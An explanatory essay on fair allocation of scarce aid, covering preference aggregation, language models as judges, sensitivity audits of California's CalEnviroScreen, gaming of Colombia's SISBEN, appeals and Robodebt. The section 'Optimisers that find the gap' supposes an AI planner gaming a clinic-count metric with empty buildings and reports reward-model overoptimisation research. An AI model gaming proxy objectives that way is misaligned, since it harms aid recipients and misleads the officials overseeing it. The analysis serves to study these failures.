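The learned ranking also depends on the mix of cases in the training data. Adding a thousand districts like Plain would lift Delta and Upland above Coast, even though nobody had given a new opinion about those three. A developer might add the extra districts just to make the data set larger.

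Pooling judgements does less harm when the disagreement resembles random noise that affects every option alike. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the learned ranking then matches the ranking by average benefit. They also prove that no method can always recover average benefit from comparisons alone, because two populations with very different needs can make identical choices.

*Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) puts a ceiling on the loss when people's choices are partly random. Let β measure how reliably they choose the option they value more. The best option can provide at most

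β × (1 + e^−β) ÷ (1 − e^−β)

times as much total benefit as the Borda winner. The ceiling is about 2.2 when β is 1 and about 10 when β is 10. Randomness helps because someone who barely prefers an option chooses it only slightly more than half the time, so the data carry some information about how much she cares. The guarantee weakens as people's answers become firmer, and many people have firm views about who deserves help.

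### Modelling the disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a model that gives each option a range of possible scores. A wide range suggests that people disagree about that option. They tested the model on chatbot data in which some raters judged answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The content of the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined. The method therefore detected the mixture without labels.

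Detecting the disagreement wasn't enough by itself to make the scoring safer. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot, an ordinary scoring model scored the harmful answer higher 25.1% of the time, while two versions of the new model did so 30.5% and 32.1% of the time. Ranking answers by the bottom of their range instead of the middle cut the new versions' rates to 20.3% and 13.4%, with little loss of helpfulness.

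Ranking aid options by the bottom of their range resembles choosing the district whose lower score is highest, and has the same weakness. It protects people without phones from a plan that pays only by phone, but it would also protect a minority that strongly opposes giving refugees anything. The researchers say that catering to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

Another remedy is to give different groups their own weights. Nowak's AllotNet, the prototype from November 2026 that learns how people would share out scarce aid, has eight sets of weights over seven ethical criteria. A separate part of the model uses details such as a participant's country, language and speed of answering to decide how to mix the eight sets for that person:

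score of an option = sum over the eight sets of (the set's share × the option's score under that set) + a small correction

The eight sets contain only 120 numbers, so an auditor can read them all.

Nowak generated 5.6 million questionnaire sessions from an invented population and tested whether the model could recover the views he had planted in them. It ranked the seven criteria in exactly the planted order. It was less accurate at sorting participants into the planted groups, scoring 0.671 on an index where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the score expected by chance. The method can therefore find opinions of the kind Nowak planted, but real people's views may not fall into groups, or may depend on something outside the seven criteria. Only 12 people had answered the real questionnaire, all as internal tests.

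Small groups are likely to be the hardest to represent. Nowak cites guidance that calls for about 200 respondents in each subgroup. A random survey would need about 10,000 people to include that many from a minority that makes up 2% of the population.

AllotNet also only postpones merging people's judgements. When its planner divides a budget, it uses a single set of weights, which a person can adjust, so somebody still has to decide how much each group counts. Nowak is keeping the names of the seven criteria secret until August 2030 so that they don't influence future participants. That is sensible for an experiment, but a working fund couldn't do the same, because people can't dispute criteria they can't see.

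### Who gets a voice

All of these methods combine only the views of the people they include. Payers have a claim to be heard because they can stop paying. But in a fund that compensates people for harm, the payers may have caused that harm, and people who owe compensation shouldn't vote on how much they owe. Claimants know most about what they need, but each also gains from rules that favour people like them.

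Officials usually consult people already on their lists, so they are less likely to hear from those the programme leaves out. The MVI panel, for instance, consulted governments and institutions, so people whose own governments neglect them had no obvious way to take part. A fund could instead interview a random sample of the people its rules exclude, including some who never applied.

Future people can't answer a questionnaire, and no model can learn their views from data. Coast's children may care far more about a sea wall than its present voters do. A government could appoint someone to argue for future residents, or reserve a share of the fund for protection that lasts several decades. People alive now would still choose the advocate or the share, and they would pay for it.

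### Sharing out donated food in Pittsburgh

One project has built such a system from people's opinions and turned it into a working algorithm. 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, collects surplus food from shops and caterers, and volunteers drive it to pantries and shelters. Its dispatchers chose the recipients by hand, and 20% of the organisations were getting 70% of the donations. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes how the researchers let the people involved design a replacement for this process.

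The study included 23 participants: three staff members, eight recipient organisations, six volunteers (one of them a couple who took part together) and six donors. Each answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two recipients should get a donation. The descriptions of the recipients gave facts such as travel time, the local poverty rate and the date of the last donation. A simple model then learned weights from each person's answers.

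The fifteen people who finished all the individual sessions also wrote their own scoring rules and compared them with the learned models, and ten preferred the learned version. One pantry director kept his own rule because he thought policy should come from principles rather than case-by-case choices, although it matched only 76% of his answers to new questions and the learned model matched 90%. A staff member found that her written rule favoured poor areas while her answers to the paired questions favoured short drives. She chose the model based on her answers because she thought it was more realistic. A person's written rule and paired answers can therefore imply different weights, and the method of asking helps determine which weights the algorithm uses.

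For each donation, every participant's model ranked every possible recipient, and a Borda count combined the rankings. Participants also said how much influence each group should have. On average they gave 46% to staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. Nearly all of them, including the donors, put donors last or tied for last. Because there were only three staff members, each one's model counted about five times as much as a recipient organisation's.

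Lee and colleagues tested the algorithm on 1,760 past donations. The half of the recipient organisations that received the fewest donations got about 20% of the total, up from about 5% under the dispatchers. The median poverty rate in the areas served rose from 18.3% to 21.6%, and the median trip fell from 6.15 miles to 5.5. The results are encouraging, but they come from a simulation, which can't show whether volunteers would have made the trips. The researchers compared the algorithm only with the dispatchers and with random choice, so the test doesn't show whether pooling 23 people's views worked better than using one thoughtful person's model.

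The people who eat the food had no model in the vote, although an employee of an animal shelter did. Lee and colleagues explain that clients usually don't know how the food reaches them and that the charity had no contact details for them, so the researchers relied on recipient organisations to speak for their clients. Pantry staff probably know a good deal about hunger in their area, but no one spoke for families who live too far from any pantry.

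The researchers also think that participants would find it almost impossible to gain by misreporting their views, because each model votes on many unpredictable donations. That seems right for any single donation, but less so for a participant whose interest is the same across donations. A large pantry could overstate how much it thinks size matters and gain a little every week.

*What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (2020) identifies another limit in San Francisco's school assignment system, where families rank schools and an algorithm assigns the places. A ranked list is a coarse and incomplete record of what a family needs. The study suggests letting families influence the rules, such as the order of the priority categories, after public discussion. In Pittsburgh, the researchers drew the factors from earlier interviews but kept only the common ones that had reliable data. A claimant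 who cares about something outside that list cannot express a view on it, however many pairs she compares.

### Language models as judges

Because asking people is slow, a fund might be tempted to ask a language model instead. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025), in *Street-Level AI*, tried this with the records of 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people who were homeless in St. Louis. Two models compared pairs of households, and a standard method turned their choices into a ranking. To keep the records private, the researchers used small models that ran on their own computers, and these models were much weaker than the best available.

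Each model ranked the same households twice. The correlations between the two rankings were between 0.13 and 0.25 for one model and between 0.03 and 0.48 for the other. A household's place in the queue therefore depended heavily on which run the city used. The rankings also had almost no relation to the city's official vulnerability scores. That is weaker evidence against the models, since the official scores have well-known faults and, for families and young people, hardly predicted whom caseworkers housed.

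Researchers also gave larger models a simpler test with ten published pairs of households. When the models saw only each household's predicted risk of becoming homeless again, seven of the eight mostly gave the better housing to the lower-risk household. This is a defensible way to get the most from a scarce place, but under US federal policy, services should consider the most vulnerable first. A city that adopted one of these models could change its policy without a vote.

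Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, separate two kinds of reliability. The first is consistency within a run, which fails if a model ranks household A ahead of B, B ahead of C, and C ahead of A, as a divided electorate can. The second is whether the model produces the same ranking from one run to the next. They tested three small models on the St. Louis records and on emergency-room patients. Llama was the most consistent within runs on all four data sets. Qwen was the least consistent on three of them, yet its final rankings were the most stable between runs on all four, so a fund that checked only one kind of reliability could easily pick the wrong model.

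When a language model controls the whole budget, it has to weigh fairness against results. In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 20 models hand out tasks to 12 smaller language models of differing ability. They scored each of the 20 by multiplying its efficiency (correct answers relative to their cost) by its fairness (how evenly it spread the tasks).

| Allocator | Fairness | Efficiency | Score |
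|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: whoever has had the fewest tasks | 0.959 | 38.9 | 36.46 |
| Rule: the most efficient recipients | 0.250 | 122.2 | 31.24 |
| Best language model (DeepSeek-V3) | 0.594 | 53.9 | 30.13 |
| Random choice | 0.817 | 33.8 | 27.63 |
| Lowest-scoring language model (GPT-5-High) | 0.415 | 44.3 | 17.97 |

Both simple rules beat every language model, and only five of the 20 models beat random choice. Shi and colleagues conclude that most models put efficiency ahead of equality. All 20 were indeed more efficient than random choice and lost much of its fairness, but none came close to the efficiency of the rule designed for it. Threats and temptations in the instructions made the models' choices fairer, but this is a worrying way to improve an allocator because applicants can also write threats.

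The models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, but newer and larger models don't necessarily judge fairness as people do. In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) compared models with 150 people on the same questions. Each person or model played one of four pirates dividing ten items and said whether its own share was acceptable or whether it would swap with another pirate. The models gave the same answer as the matching person 55% to 67% of the time. Phi-4, one of the smallest, came closest, and GPT-5.6-Terra, the most recent, agreed 61% of the time. The models applied a stricter standard of fairness than people did, and almost never accepted a swap that helped another pirate but left them worse off, though some people would. Judging one's own share is a different task from allocating aid, so these results are better evidence of the models' sense of fairness than of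 how they would run a fund.

The form of the question also changes the result. In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) found that when models divided goods themselves, the divisions did not match what people prefer, but that some models did very differently when choosing from a list of divisions. A fund could therefore get different policies depending on whether it asks a model to write a plan or choose one from a list.

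Han and colleagues trained two models on human answers. This improved the models' agreement with people unevenly, and mostly by moving them towards the most common answer to each question. The models did not learn to reproduce the spread of opinion. More data might help, but a model trained this way on the three districts could learn to answer "Coast" every time if 51 people in 100 preferred it, and its answers would not reflect the views of the other 49.

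## Testing how far the result depends on contested choices

However the government of the three districts combines its people's views, it will still make choices that a reasonable person could have made differently. It can't prove those choices right, but it can recompute the result with each alternative to see which ones change who gets paid.

### Recomputing the ranking

Saisana, Saltelli and Tarantola (2005), in *Uncertainty and sensitivity analysis techniques as tools for the quality assessment of composite indicators*, proposed doing this while building an index. Uncertainty analysis shows how much the ranking varies, and sensitivity analysis shows how much of that variation each choice causes. In practice the work has four steps:

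1. List the options that someone could reasonably defend at each stage.
2. Recompute the ranking for every combination. Ten choices with three options each give 59,049 combinations, so analysts often use a random sample.
3. Report the best and worst rank each claimant gets, instead of a single rank.
4. Work out which choice moves the ranks most.

Suppose the government hasn't yet made three choices. It could weight the indicators equally or give exposure three times the weight of each of the others. It could include the indicator for weak services or leave it out because the data are poor. And it could use the arithmetic, quadratic or geometric mean. The table gives the order of the districts under all 12 combinations, with C for Coast, D for Delta and U for Upland.

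| Weights | Services | Arithmetic | Quadratic | Geometric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Included | U, D, C | U, C, D | D, U, C |
| Exposure tripled | Included | C, D, U | C, D, U | C, D, U |
| Equal | Left out | C, D, U | C, U, D | D, C, U |
| Exposure tripled | Left out | C, D, U | C, D, U | C, D, U |

Every district comes first at least twice and last at least twice, so the honest range for each is "first to third". To find out which choice matters most for Coast, an analyst can compare its average rank under each option. It averages 2 with equal weights and 1 with exposure tripled. The share of the variation that a choice explains is

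share = variance of the average ranks under each option ÷ variance of all 12 ranks

The weights alone account for 43% of the variation in the order, the choice to include services for 19%, and the type of mean for 7%. The other 31% comes from interactions between these choices. For example, the type of mean affects the order only when the weights are equal. The government should therefore spend most of its debate on how much weight to give exposure.

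Coast comes first in eight of the 12 combinations, but that share depends on which options are listed, so it isn't the probability that Coast is the right answer. The list contains an option that favours exposure and none that favours poverty. If the government adds a third set of weights with poverty tripled, Upland comes first in all six new combinations and ties with Coast at eight out of 18 each. Whoever writes the list can influence the result, so the people likely to lose money should be able to add options to it.

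### An audit of CalEnviroScreen

Outsiders can run this test only if they have the data and the formula. *Encoding Justice with Data*, a review of American screening tools, reports that many states' indices are new, under revision or inconsistently documented. California publishes almost everything about CalEnviroScreen, which allowed Huynh, Chin and colleagues to rebuild version 4.0. Their reconstruction, described in *Potential for allocative harm in an environmental justice data tool* (2023), matched the state's designation for every tract. They published a later version of the paper in a journal as *Mitigating Allocative Tradeoffs and Harms in an Environmental Justice Data Tool* (2024).

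Varying three choices could change the designation of 16.1% of the state's 8,035 tracts, or about 1,300, which is a lot when only a quarter of tracts qualify. The choices were whether to use percentiles or z-scores, whether to multiply or average the two main scores, and whether to use the official health indicators or a longer list. Replacing percentiles with z-scores alone changed the designation of 5.3% of tracts.

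Near the cutoff, the choice between multiplying and adding scores can decide who qualifies. When the scores are multiplied, a tract scoring 9.2 on pollution and 4.3 on population narrowly misses out, while one scoring 6.5 and 6.1 gets in, even though the first tract has the higher sum.

CalEnviroScreen was least stable at the 75th percentile, the cutoff for funding. A tract there could move by 44 percentile ranks from one version of the index to another, compared with 18 for a tract at the 95th percentile. The index is therefore fairly good at identifying the worst-off places but a poor guide to which of the middling ones should qualify.

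Huynh and colleagues think 16.1% is an underestimate because they tried only a few alternatives. A defender of the index could answer that the longer list adds several illnesses at once, which is a bigger change than the "small alterations" they describe. But when they dropped each of the index's four groups of indicators in turn, between 7.4% and 16.9% of designations changed, depending on the group.

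The official formula also depends on some indicators far more than its equal weights suggest. Given one designated and one undesignated tract, someone who knew only their education levels could tell which was which about 91% of the time. Someone who knew only their pesticide use would be right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Huynh and colleagues estimated the effect of designation on funding by comparing tracts just above and just below the cutoff. These tracts should be much alike apart from their designation, so a jump in funding at the cutoff is probably an effect of designation. They found that designation raised a tract's funding by 104% between 2017 and 2021, with an uncertainty range of 62% to 145%. They estimated the total increase at $2.08 billion over four years for 2,007 tracts, or about $1 million each.

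The percentage held up under other statistical methods. The dollar figure is less certain because it applies an effect measured near the cutoff to every designated tract. It also leaves out much of the private money that follows designation, so the real total could be higher.

### Who gains from each version

Since the number of designated tracts is nearly fixed, any change to the formula moves money from some people to others. One of the official health indicators is low birthweight, which disproportionately affects Black infants. There is also a good case for including chronic kidney disease and cancer, but adding them would cause tracts with large Black populations to lose their designation.

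Suppose a tract is at the 95th percentile for low birthweight and the 60th for the two other health indicators, an average of 71.7. If the agency adds two more illnesses and the tract is at the 60th percentile for both, its average falls to 67, even though nobody's health has changed and both new indicators measure real illnesses. Black Californians also have higher rates of cancer, but the difference is smaller than for low birthweight, so adding cancer reduces the weight of the indicator that helped them most.

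The alternative model that combined all three changes designated more tracts with many poor people of colour, but fewer tracts with large populations of colour overall.

The index also undercounts immigrants because it relies on emergency-room visits for asthma. Immigrants may use emergency rooms less, or may come from countries where asthma is rarer but still have other lung diseases. When Huynh and colleagues instead used survey estimates of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, more tracts with at least 30% foreign-born residents qualified.

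They also tested how far a dishonest insider could skew the index. A computer searched through weights, scaling methods, health indicators and ways of combining the scores for the version that most favoured one political party's districts. In the districts of the party with fewer designated tracts, this could raise the number of those tracts by 39% or cut it by 34%.

There is no sign that anybody in California deliberately tilted the index. But a reviewer who checked a tilted version one setting at a time might find nothing wrong, because each setting could look like an ordinary technical choice. An agency can protect itself by settling on its method before it sees which tracts would gain.

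### The agency's reply

When the study came out, Amy Gilson, a spokesperson for the state office that builds CalEnviroScreen, said the agency was reviewing the recommendations. According to Local News Matters, she added that any change would need a robust scientific evaluation and an extensive public process, and that the methods were open so that outsiders could make such checks.

OEHHA did not change the model's structure in version 5.0. It told commenters in 2026 that altering the weights or components was "not feasible" for this version, and that it would consider suggestions about the weights when it evaluates climate data for the next one. It discussed a cancer indicator with its community partners, but they agreed that the available data didn't fully reflect the risks in disadvantaged communities. On its online map, it added a note to tracts whose scores had changed sharply, advising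 users to look for local evidence.

CalMatters (2026) reports that six tracts in San Francisco's Chinatown and Tenderloin were in the top quarter in the January draft but not in the final July version. Between the two versions, the agency corrected errors like those at Hunters Point. Gilson said that the corrections made only "very minor changes" to the scores of some Bay Area tracts. This is compatible with the complaint about the six tracts, because a minor change in score can move a tract near the cutoff out of the top quarter.

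One Chinatown tract scored 74.52, just below the cutoff of 75. The San Francisco Environment Department's *Proposed Amendments to CalEPA's 2026 Disadvantaged Communities Designation* (2026) asks the state to round scores to the nearest whole number, which would let in this tract and roughly 45 others across the state. But rounding would only move the cutoff to 74.5, and a tract at 74.49 would then narrowly miss it.

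### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to accept a claimant that qualifies under any of several versions of the index. California already does something like this when it keeps earlier designations. Huynh and colleagues calculate that combining the current and previous versions cut the index's sensitivity by 40.7%, and that adding their alternative model would bring the reduction to 71%. Adding the alternative model would also increase the number of designated tracts by 10%, so each tract would get about 9% less on average if total funding stayed the same.

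These percentages make the remedy look better than it is, because some of the improvement comes from designating more places. A list that designated every tract in California would have no sensitivity, since no change to the formula could alter it, but it would be useless. The better argument for combining models is that groups favored by different versions no longer have to compete for the same spots.

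Including tracts from earlier designations already dilutes the money substantially. OEHHA's *SB 535 Disadvantaged Communities* lists 2,268 tracts in the final designation of September 2026 that qualify on current scores and 436 that overlap with earlier designations. If the money were split equally, each tract would get about 16% less than if only the first group counted. San Francisco asked the state to widen the cutoff to the top 35%, or else to include tracts within half a mile of a top-quarter tract. The 35% cutoff would have made the top-scoring group about 40% larger. The state kept the cutoff at 25%, warning that a broad threshold would spread the money too thinly to help.

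The state tested at least one of its own choices, which was how much of a new tract must overlap an old designated one to inherit its status. CalEPA's *Preliminary 2026 Designation of Disadvantaged Communities Pursuant to Senate Bill 535* (2026) reports that the number of tracts differed by only two across requirements from 15% to 50%, so the agency chose 25%. Sensitivity analysis like this is useful because it settles the argument over which value to choose. But according to Pruitt (2026) of the California Environmental Justice Alliance, the state didn't show the public the data or modelling behind most of the options under discussion.

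Another remedy is to stop using a single score. In The Upstream Evidence Project's *2026 DAC Designation* (2026), Huynh and two colleagues urge the state to send clean-water money to places with dirty water and clean-up money to places near toxic sites. Clean air would then not disqualify a tract from water money. A former federal tool worked roughly this way. A tract could qualify, for example, if it was in the worst tenth for wastewater discharge and above the 65th percentile for low income.

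This removes the exchange rate between water and air from the index, but the legislature then has to make the same trade-off when it decides how much to spend on each. It's still an improvement, since legislators vote on budgets in public. The federal tool's cutoffs would need testing too.

The letter also welcomes the state's category for tracts in the worst 5% for pollution as a step in this direction. The category includes only tracts that have no overall score, and covers nine in total.

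Tiered funding pays claimants according to how certain their case is. Suppose a fund has $100 million, and its index selects 100 places to receive $1 million each. Recomputing the index shows that 80 of them qualify under every defensible version, while the other 20 are among 40 places that qualify under only some versions. The fund could pay the 80 in full and give each of the 40 $500,000, so that none of the 40 loses everything because of a technical choice. The drawback is that $500,000 may not be enough to build anything.

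A lottery among the 40 avoids that problem. The fund draws 20 names and pays each $1 million. Everyone in the group has the same expected payment as under the tiers, but the winners get enough to finish a project. Comparing winners with losers also gives good evidence about what the money achieves, because only chance decides who wins.

Shomik Jain, Kathleen Creel and Ashia Wilson argued in 2024 that when machine learning is used to allocate scarce resources, the allocation should often be random. One reason is that a person with a slightly weaker claim still has a claim, and a strict ranking gives her no chance. The other is that models repeat their mistakes. If a fund uses the same model for five rounds, someone it wrongly ranks just below the cutoff loses all five times. With a fresh draw at even odds in each round, she would have about a 3% chance of losing every time.

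Lotteries have drawbacks too. Some winners will need the money less than some losers, and an official who dislikes the result may be tempted to draw again. The fund also has to decide how close two claims must be to count as tied. If California included every tract within 22 points of its cutoff (half of the 44-point range), the draw would include 44% of tracts, and a tract at the 96th percentile would have the same odds as one at the 54th. It would be fairer to set each tract's odds by the share of defensible versions of the index that select it. Huynh and colleagues suggest a similar lottery, weighted by scores and uncertainty. A lottery makes least sense where the index is reliable, or where a life is at stake and the need is clear.

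### When a better prediction isn't worth buying

A fund can also spend money on making its ranking more accurate. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues offer a way to compare this with paying more people. They calculate how much good a programme does at each combination of data quality, number of recipients and payment size, always assuming that it chooses recipients as well as its data allow. A budget is well spent when the last dollar does equal good in each use:

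gain from paying more people ÷ its cost = gain from better data ÷ its cost

If the left side is larger, the fund should move money from data to payments.

They tested this on a survey of 4,694 Ethiopian households, about a third of them poor. A short interview to estimate how poor a household was cost $13, and a payment was $100. They started from a fairly typical programme, which had interviewed 20% of households and could pay 5%. Judged by the number of poor households reached, paying an extra 1% of households did far more good than interviewing an extra 1%, but cost about eight times as much. The extra benefit and the extra cost cancelled out, so the programme already had the right balance and should expand both with a larger budget.

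Then they kept the households, costs and prediction method the same but changed the objective to one that values a dollar more the poorer the recipient is. This is the same formula that favoured accurate targeting in Bangladesh. The advice reversed, and the programme should now spend less on payments and more on interviews. A new programme should put much of its early budget into interviews.

The best payment size also depended on the budget. With 20% of households interviewed, large payments to a few people worked best for small budgets, but above a certain budget the best choice switched abruptly to small payments for many. This abrupt switch disappeared when the amount of interviewing could also vary. Rules of thumb from one programme may therefore be wrong for another.

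Sometimes a simple rule makes a complicated model unnecessary. Using German labour records, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues studied how well an employment office could identify people likely to be out of work for at least a year. Most of the benefit came from data on a person's past dealings with the employment agency, and adding other data helped little. Once an office has this information, it would do better to hire more caseworkers than to add more data.

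More accurate prediction therefore helps least when a few known facts already capture most of what can be predicted. In simplified models it also helps relatively little when a programme can serve only a tiny share of those in need, though the Ethiopian case shows that the choice of objective can reverse this. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues say that evaluators often choose the measure of success somewhat arbitrarily. That measure is also a contested choice, and it may well be the most influential one.

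### Claimants who adjust to the score

All these tests treat the data as fixed. But once money depends on a score, people have a reason to change the data behind it. The best-documented case comes from Colombia.

In the 1990s Colombia began using a poverty score called SISBEN to decide who could get subsidised health insurance and other benefits. Municipal staff interviewed households about things like housing and schooling, and a formula turned the answers into a score from 0 to 100. In towns, households scoring 47 or less generally qualified. In a 2011 study, the economists Adriana Camacho and Emily Conover found that in the early years some municipalities submitted suspiciously many interviews with almost identical answers. They also found that after municipal officials learned the formula in the late 1990s, far more households scored just below 47 than just above it.

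Real poverty doesn't change abruptly at 47 points, so somebody was adjusting the answers. The change at that score was larger where mayoral elections were more competitive, which suggests that local politicians were using eligibility to win votes. The government introduced a new formula in 2003 and kept it secret.

Secrecy makes a score harder to game, but it would also have prevented the CalEnviroScreen audit, and it leaves rejected claimants, like those in Jordan, unable to see what counted against them. Other defences have fewer drawbacks. A government can assign the interviews to people who gain nothing from the results, check a random sample by visiting, and look for an unusual cluster of scores next to the cutoff. It can also replace the cutoff with a gradual decline in the odds of receiving aid. If those odds fall steadily from 100% at a score of 37 to zero at 57, lowering a score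 by one point raises them by only five percentage points, whereas one point at a strict cutoff can decide whether a claimant receives the whole benefit.

Claimants don't always adjust their behavior as much as officials fear. In a nationwide experiment in Indonesia, which Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues described in 2020, the government added questions about flat-screen televisions to its poverty census in some provinces. Households there later reported owning fewer televisions, though the effect faded, and television sales did not fall. Households underreported their televisions rather than giving them up, so verifying answers probably matters more than avoiding indicators that people could change.

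### Optimisers that find the gap

An AI planner can exploit the same gap between index and need even if no one intends it. Suppose the government tells a planner to lower the three districts' vulnerability scores as cheaply as possible, and measures services by the number of clinics per thousand people. With $10 million, the planner can open ten staffed clinics at $1 million each or put up 50 empty buildings, at $200,000 each, that count as clinics, and it will choose the buildings. An official comparing a handful of proposals would probably never have seen the empty-building option.

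The danger grows with the number of plans the planner can search. Suppose each plan's score is its true benefit plus an independent error, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 points. The best-scoring of ten plans will then score about 22 points above average but be only about 11 points better. The best-scoring of 1,000 will score about 46 points above average and be about 23 points better. Searching more plans still helps, but the exaggeration doubles from about 11 points to about 23.

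Suppose that one plan in 1,000 has an error, like the empty clinics, large enough to put it at the top of any list. A planner that considers ten plans will encounter such a plan about 1% of the time. One that considers 10,000 will almost certainly find one and choose it.

Experiments with language models show the same pattern. In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, then at OpenAI, used one large scoring model in place of human judgement and trained other models to imitate it. They then optimised a chatbot's answers to score highly on the imitations. The imitations' scores kept rising, while the original model's scores rose, levelled off and then fell. Training the imitations on more data delayed the fall.

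As a partial defence, the government can score the planner's proposal under every version of the index that the list of defensible choices allows, and reject it if it does well under only one. This would catch a plan that relies on a peculiar set of weights, but it would also reject some good plans that look unusual. It won't catch a flaw that all the versions share. If every version counts clinics without checking for staff, the 50 empty buildings will pass every test, so the government also has to send someone to visit a sample of the clinics.

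## Appeals, revision and responsibility

Suppose an inspector visits one of the planner's 50 clinics and finds an empty building. The company that supplied the planner can say it met the objective the government set. The health ministry can blame the software, and the statistics office can say it only counts clinics. Unless someone is responsible for the whole objective, the inspector cannot report the problem to anyone able to change it.

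Real schemes also divide responsibility. In California, the legislature sets the share of carbon-market money for disadvantaged communities, CalEPA decides which tracts count as disadvantaged, OEHHA builds CalEnviroScreen, the index behind that decision, and other agencies use the index for their own grants. OEHHA acknowledges that it can't track every use of the index, so it can't ensure that agencies use it properly. When people commented on their tracts' designation, OEHHA passed the comments to CalEPA, which later held its own consultation. This division lets statisticians correct a figure without deciding who gets money, but a resident has to work out which office made the choice that hurt her and may have to argue her case twice.

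### Three kinds of appeal

A family can object to a decision in three ways, and each needs a different remedy. For example, the family with a fridge and four children scored $2.80 on the proxy means test, just above the $2.60 cutoff, and the fridge accounted for $0.80 of that score.

In a data appeal, the family says the record is wrong. For example, the interviewer may have recorded a fridge that belongs to the neighbours. An official can check this in minutes, and the family qualifies with the corrected score of $2.00.

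In a rule appeal, the record is accurate but the family disputes how the formula uses it. For example, a family might argue that the formula shouldn't count a fridge that came with their rented house, because it isn't evidence of their income. An official can't fairly make an exception for one family, because the same argument applies to every tenant whose landlord supplied the fridge. Only the owner of the objective can decide whether to change the formula, and on a fixed budget the change would take aid away from some families who now receive it.

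In an outcome appeal, the family accepts the record and the formula but says the result is wrong in its case because its only earner lost her job last week. A reviewer can make an exception without changing the formula. She needs the authority to do so and money in reserve. If the fund has promised its whole budget, she can help this family only by taking aid from another.

Appealing a rule is harder when the fund uses a learned model, because there is no set figure like the $0.80 for the family to dispute. The fund can still rerun the model without the fridge and tell the family whether the result would have changed.

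Appeals to correct data are the easiest for an agency to offer, because they don't require it to reconsider the choices behind its formula. But Jordan's online objection process can't help a woman whose foreign husband and children the formula ignores, because the data in her file is correct.

Appeals against individual outcomes can also fail to change a bad rule. From 2015, the Australian scheme that became known as Robodebt calculated welfare debts by spreading a person's annual income evenly over the year. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months and claimed benefits for the other six appeared to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including while on benefits. In 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled in several cases that this averaging couldn't prove a debt. The government did not appeal, and kept using the method on other people until 2019. The tribunal didn't publish those rulings,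 so most people with the same complaint never heard of them. A fund can guard against this by recording the reason for every successful appeal and requiring the rule's owner to respond when the same reason keeps coming up.

### How California handled its comments

Before drafting CalEnviroScreen 5.0, OEHHA worked with eight community organisations to design the update, including the California Environmental Justice Alliance and Physicians for Social Responsibility in Los Angeles. The agency kept the final decision and adopted proposals only if they had scientific support and were technically feasible. It published the draft on 28 January 2026, held seven workshops, received more than 100 comments, and released the final version on 1 July.

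The most productive complaint came from Bayview-Hunters Point in San Francisco, where a residents' steering committee and local groups questioned the draft's diesel and hazardous-waste figures. OEHHA added the missing diesel emissions and corrected the entry for a misplaced waste producer. It also corrected data on fine particles and clean-up sites in response to other comments.

These were data appeals, and they succeeded within five months. The residents only had to notice that a number was implausible for streets they knew, without understanding the formula or finding the cause. The missing diesel source was a gap in the draft's data, so the correction probably also helped tracts where nobody had complained. The misplaced waste producer was a local error, and OEHHA might never have found a similar one in a tract with no organised residents.

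OEHHA put off every rule appeal, that is, every request to change the index's weights or structure. It said that it had refined the model over many years with communities across the state and that major changes needed longer research and consultation. Five months is a short time to rebuild an index, but putting off these requests meant that the public comment period began after the chance to influence the structure had passed, and only the invited groups had been involved earlier.

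Some commenters complained that the co-design process had left out local governments and regulated industries, and asked for more rural and tribal representation. OEHHA answered that it had invited community groups because of earlier requests, and that anyone could take part in the workshops. Polluters have a stake in how the state measures pollution, which is a good reason to keep them out of the first stage, but that reason applies less to city governments.

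OEHHA made appeals easier when it chose the data for its new diabetes indicator. It rejected a state health survey because it couldn't publish the survey's raw values, and used federal estimates instead so that outsiders could reproduce the scores. Unpublished data might have been more accurate, but residents would have had no way to challenge it.

Piedmont Exedra's *California's polluted communities could miss out on billions under state's flawed system* reports that the researchers who audited the previous version proposed an external committee of specialists and community leaders to spot ethical problems the agency missed. OEHHA may now set up an advisory group for its climate work. That group could hear appeals against the rules between versions, while there is still time to act on them.

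### The federal tool that disappeared

The United States had a national index for a similar purpose, the Climate and Economic Justice Screening Tool. President Biden ordered it in January 2021 and set a goal that 40% of the benefits of certain federal spending should reach disadvantaged communities. The White House Council on Environmental Quality published a trial version in February 2022 and the first full version that November.

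The tool grouped its burdens into eight categories (climate change, energy, health, housing, legacy pollution, transport, water and workforce development) and did not combine them into an overall score. The climate burdens were expected losses of crops, buildings and lives from natural hazards, and projected risks of flood and wildfire. A census tract generally qualified if it reached the 90th percentile on at least one burden and the 65th for its share of low-income households. For workforce burdens such as unemployment, the second condition was instead that more than 10% of adults lacked a high-school diploma. The lands of federally recognised tribes qualified automatically. The first full version selected 27,251 tracts, more than a third of the country's total.

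This method lets a tract qualify because of one severe problem, which an average might hide. But it ignores how problems add up. A low-income tract at the 91st percentile for one burden qualified, while an equally poor tract at the 89th percentile for every burden did not. In 2024 a National Academies committee recommended that the council account for cumulative burdens.

The fiercest argument was about the council's decision to leave out race. Brenda Mallory, the council's chair, said she wanted a tool that would survive, and officials expected lawsuits against one that used race. They had reason to, because American courts apply their strictest test to government decisions based on race, and in 2021 judges had blocked a federal programme of debt relief for farmers of colour.

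Critics, including some of the administration's own advisers, answered that race predicts exposure to pollution even among people with similar incomes. A middle-income Black neighbourhood next to a refinery could therefore fail to qualify because of the income condition. The news site Grist found in 2022 that tracts with more residents of colour were more likely to qualify, because the burdens the tool measures tend to correlate with race. But this didn't help neighbourhoods like the one by the refinery. The full version added a measure based on 1930s federal maps that marked many Black neighbourhoods as bad risks for mortgages. This accounted for some past discrimination without using anybody's race, but only in cities the maps covered.

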